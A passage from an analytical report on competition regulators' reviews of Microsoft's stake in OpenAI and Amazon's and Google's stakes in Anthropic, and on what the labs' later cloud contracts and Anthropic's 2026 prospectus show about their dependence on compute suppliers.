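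OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had either material influence or de facto control. It said that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. In September 2024 it made a further submission about Microsoft's position on five "critical inputs". The CMA redacted the list of inputs and what OpenAI said about them, but reported that OpenAI gave examples of Microsoft using them as leverage, and that OpenAI still wanted to honour the bargain Microsoft had struck when it first invested.

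OpenAI, which should know best, had moved some way towards the institutes' view. But by then it wanted to restructure and needed more compute than its existing arrangements provided, so it had reason to want a regulator to worry about Microsoft's leverage. Its earlier denials had suited it just as well, because they might have ended the investigation. The internal documents are better evidence than either company's submissions, and the CMA relied on them heavily.

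### Influence without control

The CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI and used it to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims. But Microsoft could not determine those plans, since OpenAI had found new investors, compute suppliers and commercial partners in ways that did not suit Microsoft. Microsoft's influence had therefore not increased to de facto control, which meant there was no relevant merger situation and the CMA had no power to judge the partnership's effect on competition. The CMA said its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

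The CMA's findings support von Thun and Hanley's claim that Microsoft could shape OpenAI's commercial strategy. They give little support to the rest of the claim because, according to the CMA, OpenAI chose its own research and the non-profit controlled its day-to-day management.

The finding also applies only to the partnership as it stood in March 2025. The CMA said it had reached its view "particularly in light of recent developments" that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for compute. It did not say whether it would have found de facto control a year earlier. The Apple deal and ChatGPT Enterprise suggest it would not have, as both came before the January changes, but the CMA's wording suggests that those changes made the decision easier.

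### Anthropic and its two investors

The CMA reached a firmer conclusion about Google, finding in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (November 2024) that it did not have even material influence over Anthropic. Google held only non-voting shares, had no board seat and supplied compute on a non-exclusive basis. However, it had the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, under a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of those rights only in April 2024, through its inquiry into Amazon, which shows how little outsiders could see of these relationships.

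Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and the CMA noted that they might not want what Google wanted. Anthropic told the CMA that it did not consider the effects on its investors' own businesses when setting its commercial strategy, and the internal documents were consistent with this. The CMA found no sign of Anthropic deferring to Google, and their frequent contact was mostly about technical matters.

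Anthropic also appeared to have arranged its suppliers so that it did not depend on any one of them. In 2023 Amazon was its primary cloud provider and Google also supplied compute, and Anthropic sold its models through both companies' platforms as well as directly. This is good evidence that Google could not steer Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic could have managed if it had lost both suppliers. Merger reviews usually examine what one investor can do to one company, so a lab that plays two giants off against each other will tend to look independent, even if losing both would put it in serious trouble. The CMA did accept that, in principle, two non-exclusive suppliers could each have material influence.

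Amazon was the harder case because it was the larger supplier, but the CMA did not need to decide whether it had material influence over Anthropic, which Amazon consistently denied. In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA resolved the case on size instead. Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied 25 percent or more in the UK.

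Besides consulting Amazon, Anthropic had to notify it first of any potential change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer within a set time, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. This right could discourage other companies from bidding, though it doesn't let Amazon run Anthropic. The CMA said that the consultation and advice rights, along with the other parts of the deal, could in principle contribute to material influence, so its decision doesn't prove that Anthropic is independent.

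### The market behind the partnerships

The CMA also investigated the cloud market as a whole, which did not require it to find that one company controlled another. Its *Cloud services market investigation*, published on 31 July 2025, concluded that competition was not working well. AWS and Microsoft each had up to 40 percent of UK customers' spending on cloud services, and Google was a distant third. Customers found it hard to switch providers or use several at once, partly because of egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out. Microsoft also charged AWS and Google much more for some of its business software than it charged customers on Azure. IT Pro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report* reported that both companies objected to the findings.

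This supports the institutes' claim that cloud supply is concentrated, but most of it concerns ordinary businesses. According to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful” cloud dominance*, the CMA thought AI still had a limited influence on cloud competition but expected that influence to grow. Earlier, in January 2025, the CMA had provisionally treated the specialised computing used for AI as a separate market and found that Microsoft, AWS and Google all had strong positions in it. This finding is the most relevant to the labs, and it is better evidence about their suppliers than the institutes' two-thirds figure.

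The investigators recommended that the CMA's board give priority to considering Microsoft and AWS for "strategic market status" in cloud services. This status lets the CMA impose binding rules on a company's conduct even without a merger. That makes it better suited than merger law to a problem in which many customers depend on the same few suppliers.

The board instead held off on investigating cloud services and accepted voluntary steps from Microsoft and Amazon, as set out in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published on 31 March. The two companies agreed to steps including waiving egress fees for at least 180 days for UK customers switching provider, and connecting their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The law firm Macfarlanes called the decision a surprise in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*,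 and expected it to raise doubts about whether the CMA was underusing its powers. The steps would make little difference to a frontier lab, because they don't address exclusivity clauses, spending commitments or software written for one company's chips.

The board instead ordered an investigation of Microsoft's business software, such as Windows and Office. In that investigation, which began in May 2026, the labs appear mainly as Microsoft's competitors. The CMA wants businesses to be able to combine Microsoft's programs with other companies' AI tools, and it named Anthropic's Claude Enterprise among the products already competing with Microsoft's Copilot.

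On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. The same day, in an update to *Business software and cloud services* (2026), it said AWS and Microsoft could do more to improve choice in the cloud. In November it asked cloud developers for evidence on two of the technical obstacles to using several clouds. The CMA must reach its final decision on Microsoft's software by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

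## What the labs' deals since 2025 show about their dependence

The CMA judged Microsoft's influence over OpenAI as it stood in March 2025. Since then, the two companies have dropped most of the terms that restricted OpenAI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars with more suppliers than before. If the labs were independent in name only, they should have struggled to loosen their original partners' terms or to sign with those partners' competitors.

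### OpenAI and Microsoft

In October 2025 OpenAI completed the restructuring that Microsoft could have held up. The business became a public benefit corporation under the non-profit's control, and Microsoft received about 27 percent of it. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over new computing capacity, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Azure remained the only cloud for OpenAI's API.

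OpenAI was already buying cloud computing from companies other than Microsoft. By September 2025, its contracts with CoreWeave were worth up to $22.4 billion. That month, press reports put a new contract with Oracle at about $300 billion over roughly five years. In November, OpenAI agreed to spend $38 billion with AWS. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that it also had a deal with Google Cloud, so it was buying from all three big providers. According to index.vn, Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI enlarged its AWS contract.

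Microsoft thought this might breach its exclusive rights and considered suing both companies, according to Quartz (2026). In April OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in a memo that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's ability to reach business customers on the clouds they already used. The memo supports the institutes' claim that exclusivity held OpenAI back, although OpenAI was trying to end the restriction at the time.

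Microsoft (2026) announced new terms with OpenAI on 27 April. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud, though they appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. Microsoft lost its exclusive right to sell the models and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

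If Microsoft controlled OpenAI, OpenAI would probably not have signed its deal with Amazon. But OpenAI freed itself from Microsoft's terms partly by taking Amazon's money, and it still pays Microsoft a great deal. In the OpenAI accounts analysed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, payments to Microsoft made up about 81 percent of the direct cost of OpenAI's sales and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs.

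### Anthropic's new suppliers

Anthropic had two cloud partners at the start of 2025, Amazon and Google, and has since added Microsoft. In October 2025 it announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs. The next month Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Google and Amazon both invested more in Anthropic in the spring of 2026.

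Outsiders could see little of these contracts until October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. US law requires a company doing so to publish a prospectus that describes its finances, large contracts and risks. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists the minimum amounts Anthropic must spend:

- $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033
- $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036
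- $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it, though it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Amazon's minimum averages $11 billion a year, up from $0.8 billion under the 2023 deal.

The prospectus also shows how closely investment and cloud purchases can be linked. According to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Amazon has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion more in financing, available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon. These terms are public, whereas the FTC staff had found signs of such a link in confidential documents.

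Circular spending nevertheless accounts for less of Anthropic's business than it did in 2023. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. Revenue from customers must therefore have covered most of its cloud bills.

Suppliers outside the three big clouds have also become much more important. Anthropic can buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX by 2029. Once SpaceX delivers all of it, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is more than its combined minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft of roughly $34 billion a year. But SpaceX is a doubtful source of independence, because from early 2027 either side can cancel the deal on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the competing Grok models.

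Anthropic is also setting up its own data centres, in a project called Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other companies will find the sites and power and manage the buildings, while Anthropic leases the equipment for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Broadcom, a chip company that works with Google on TPUs, has offered to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for this rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic can let the interest build up instead of paying it in cash.

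The table compares the two labs' positions. Figures for early 2024 are the best public ones, and some of the contracts remain secret.

| | OpenAI, early 2024 | OpenAI, late 2026 | Anthropic, early 2024 | Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main suppliers | Microsoft | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google, CoreWeave | Amazon, Google | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX |
| Cloud investors' stakes | Microsoft, reportedly close to half | Microsoft, about 27% in October 2025; Amazon, investing up to $50 billion | Amazon and Google, non-voting minority stakes | Amazon 14.6% and Google 13.4%, both non-voting; Microsoft also holds shares |
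| Spending commitments | "Billions" to Microsoft | A further $250 billion to Microsoft; over $38 billion to Amazon; reportedly $300 billion to Oracle | $4 billion to Amazon; at least $3 billion to Google | At least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft |
| Exclusivity | Azure only | None, but products appear first on Azure | None known | None known |
| Compute outside the three big clouds | None known | Oracle and CoreWeave | None known | SpaceX, smaller clouds and leased data centres |

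### Several suppliers, but often the same ones

OpenAI and Anthropic both depend less on any single provider than they did in early 2024. The change is greater for OpenAI, which had only one provider then. Anthropic has also built software that moves work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, which it told investors took years of investment. This software partly answers the FTC staff's worry about labs that write their software for one company's chips.

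The labs' dependence on the three clouds as a group has fallen much less. Both labs now buy from all three, and Amazon and Microsoft each own part of both labs. Anthropic or OpenAI can seek better terms from Amazon by threatening to give more work to Microsoft, but that threat is weaker if the two clouds don't much care which lab wins. Nothing in the public documents shows that Amazon and Microsoft compete less because they own part of both labs, and Microsoft's reported anger at the Amazon deal suggests that they still compete hard.

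In early November, Microsoft, Google and Amazon accounted for $276.2 billion, or 31 percent, of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in purchase commitments. That share probably understates Google's importance, because it leaves out the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on TPU computing, partly from Google, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* also describes a reported plan for a finance vehicle to buy about $36 billion of TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for data centres in four US states. Under this plan, Anthropic would still depend on Google for chips, even though it would no longer depend on Google's cloud.

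Anthropic has become more dependent on the cloud companies for customers. Sales through the three companies' marketplaces provided about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026). The companies take a fee on these sales and can see what Anthropic charges there. Many of these customers could presumably buy from Anthropic directly, but some can't easily. SOMO gives the example of the European Parliament, which chose Claude for its historical archives from the models available on AWS because EU institutions had a purchasing agreement with Amazon.

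SOMO found that ten of 12 start-ups relied on the three clouds for infrastructure and 11 used Nvidia's chips. Three of the 12 did not sell through the big clouds. Microsoft had hired most of the staff of one, Inflection, and Amazon had hired most of the staff of another, Adept. The third, Aleph Alpha of Germany, had given up developing large models.

Twelve companies is a small sample, though, and a yes-or-no count of reliance doesn't show changes like OpenAI's move from one cloud to several. SOMO also found that Microsoft rushed to host DeepSeek's models, even though they competed with OpenAI's. That counts against von Thun and Hanley's fear that cloud companies would favour the labs they had invested in.

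A 2025 study of start-ups well beyond the leading labs compared Amazon, Microsoft and Google with other large technology companies, venture-capital firms and start-up accelerators. It found that the three invested about as often as the largest venture-capital firms and were more likely to be the lead or only investor in the start-ups they funded. The researchers concluded that the cloud companies could make these start-ups serve their interests. That may be true of a small company that relies on free cloud credits, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because a start-up with only one investor may simply have failed to attract others. The comparison is even weaker evidence about Anthropic, which could raise money on the stock market.

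### The labs' case for their independence

Anthropic's public case rests on its choice of suppliers, its governance and its revenue. Amazon and Google hold shares without votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's seven co-founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters through a single special share. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects most of the board. A cloud company could therefore buy many more shares without gaining a vote. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it waived a limit on converting them, but those shares would not carry votes either.

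These arrangements rule out control through the shares, but the institutes worried more about a supplier that could withhold computing or money. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers might prioritize their own needs or those of "competitors in which they have invested", and might use what they learn about its business to compete with it. Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that any supplier has done these things.

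An investor can also hurt a lab without using a contract or a vote. In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told government officials that researchers had used Anthropic's Fable 5 model to get information for cyberattacks, and the government ordered Anthropic to shut down that model and another, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. Jassy may have had good reasons, but if Amazon could steer Anthropic, it could have had the model withdrawn without involving the government.

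The labs' best argument against dependence is probably their revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. In November it sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). With that much revenue and capital, Anthropic no longer needs a cloud company to pay its bills. But it still accepted their investment. Google bought about $10 billion of shares at the same price in a separate sale, in which Microsoft and Nvidia also took part.

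Lina Khan, who began the FTC's study, told Axios that the cloud companies' stakes in the newer deals created "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, was more concerned about how much Anthropic had committed to pay. In *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, Scherer (2026) calculated that Anthropic owed at least $582 billion in commitments it could not cancel to five companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and the chip designer AMD). He called these commitments effectively debts, because Anthropic must pay whether or not it can afford to.

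Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $276.2 billion of that total, so more than half of it must be owed to Broadcom and AMD. By this measure, Anthropic's largest obligations are to chip companies, which neither institute put at the centre of its 2023 argument.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can often leave at short notice. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments falls due in the 12 months from the end of September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The danger is real but not immediate, because Anthropic's savings and the money from its share sale would cover almost three years of payments at that pace.

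Scherer expects trouble because fierce competition between labs with similar models will stop Anthropic from raising its prices. The Open Markets Institute had earlier worried that the cloud deals would weaken competition. Both views can be right if the labs compete for customers while their suppliers collect the money, which is close to what AI Now argued in 2025. But if Anthropic's revenue collapses, its suppliers will not collect all of that money.

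### How much the cloud companies depend on the labs

The commitments have made the labs very important customers. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment equals about 19 percent of AWS's backlog (business contracted but not yet delivered) at the end of September 2026, by Sean's calculation. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its $625 billion backlog from business customers. The cloud companies also stand to gain or lose a lot from changes in the labs' share prices. Amazon's private investments gained $62.9 billion in value between January and September 2026, mostly because of its Anthropic shares, according to Lichtenberg.

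This gives the labs some protection. Microsoft would damage its own sales and investment if it cut off OpenAI, which makes the Parler precedent look even weaker. How much bargaining power this gives the labs depends on how scarce compute is. While compute is scarce, Amazon can rent the machines to someone else if Anthropic leaves. In a glut, Amazon would need Anthropic far more, but Anthropic would also most regret its minimum payments. The two sides would then probably have to renegotiate, and a lab with $131 billion in the bank would be in a much stronger position than one that had run out of money.

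### Whether compute still decides who competes

The institutes' argument assumes that a lab cannot compete without enormous amounts of compute. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, complicates this assumption by crediting better algorithms, rather than more compute, with most of the recent growth in what models can do. But he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

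The two claims fit together, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments use compute. Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this. In the first half of 2026 it spent around $9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Running its models for customers cost $2.4 billion, and much of the rest presumably went on research and training. A lab with clever researchers and fewer chips can therefore stay competitive for a time, as DeepSeek did, but it can test fewer ideas.

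Anthropic has an interest in the answer, because it had just sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and investors have more reason to pay that if its advantage lies in its research rather than in machines it rents from competitors. It also wants governments to help slow the development of the most powerful models, and rules that limit compute would affect it differently from rules based on what models can do. In its prospectus, where it had reason to stress the risks, it told investors that developing frontier models depended on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Its contracts are stronger evidence than either statement, since a company that thought it could manage with far less compute would be unlikely to commit to spending $900.9 billion, mostly on computing.
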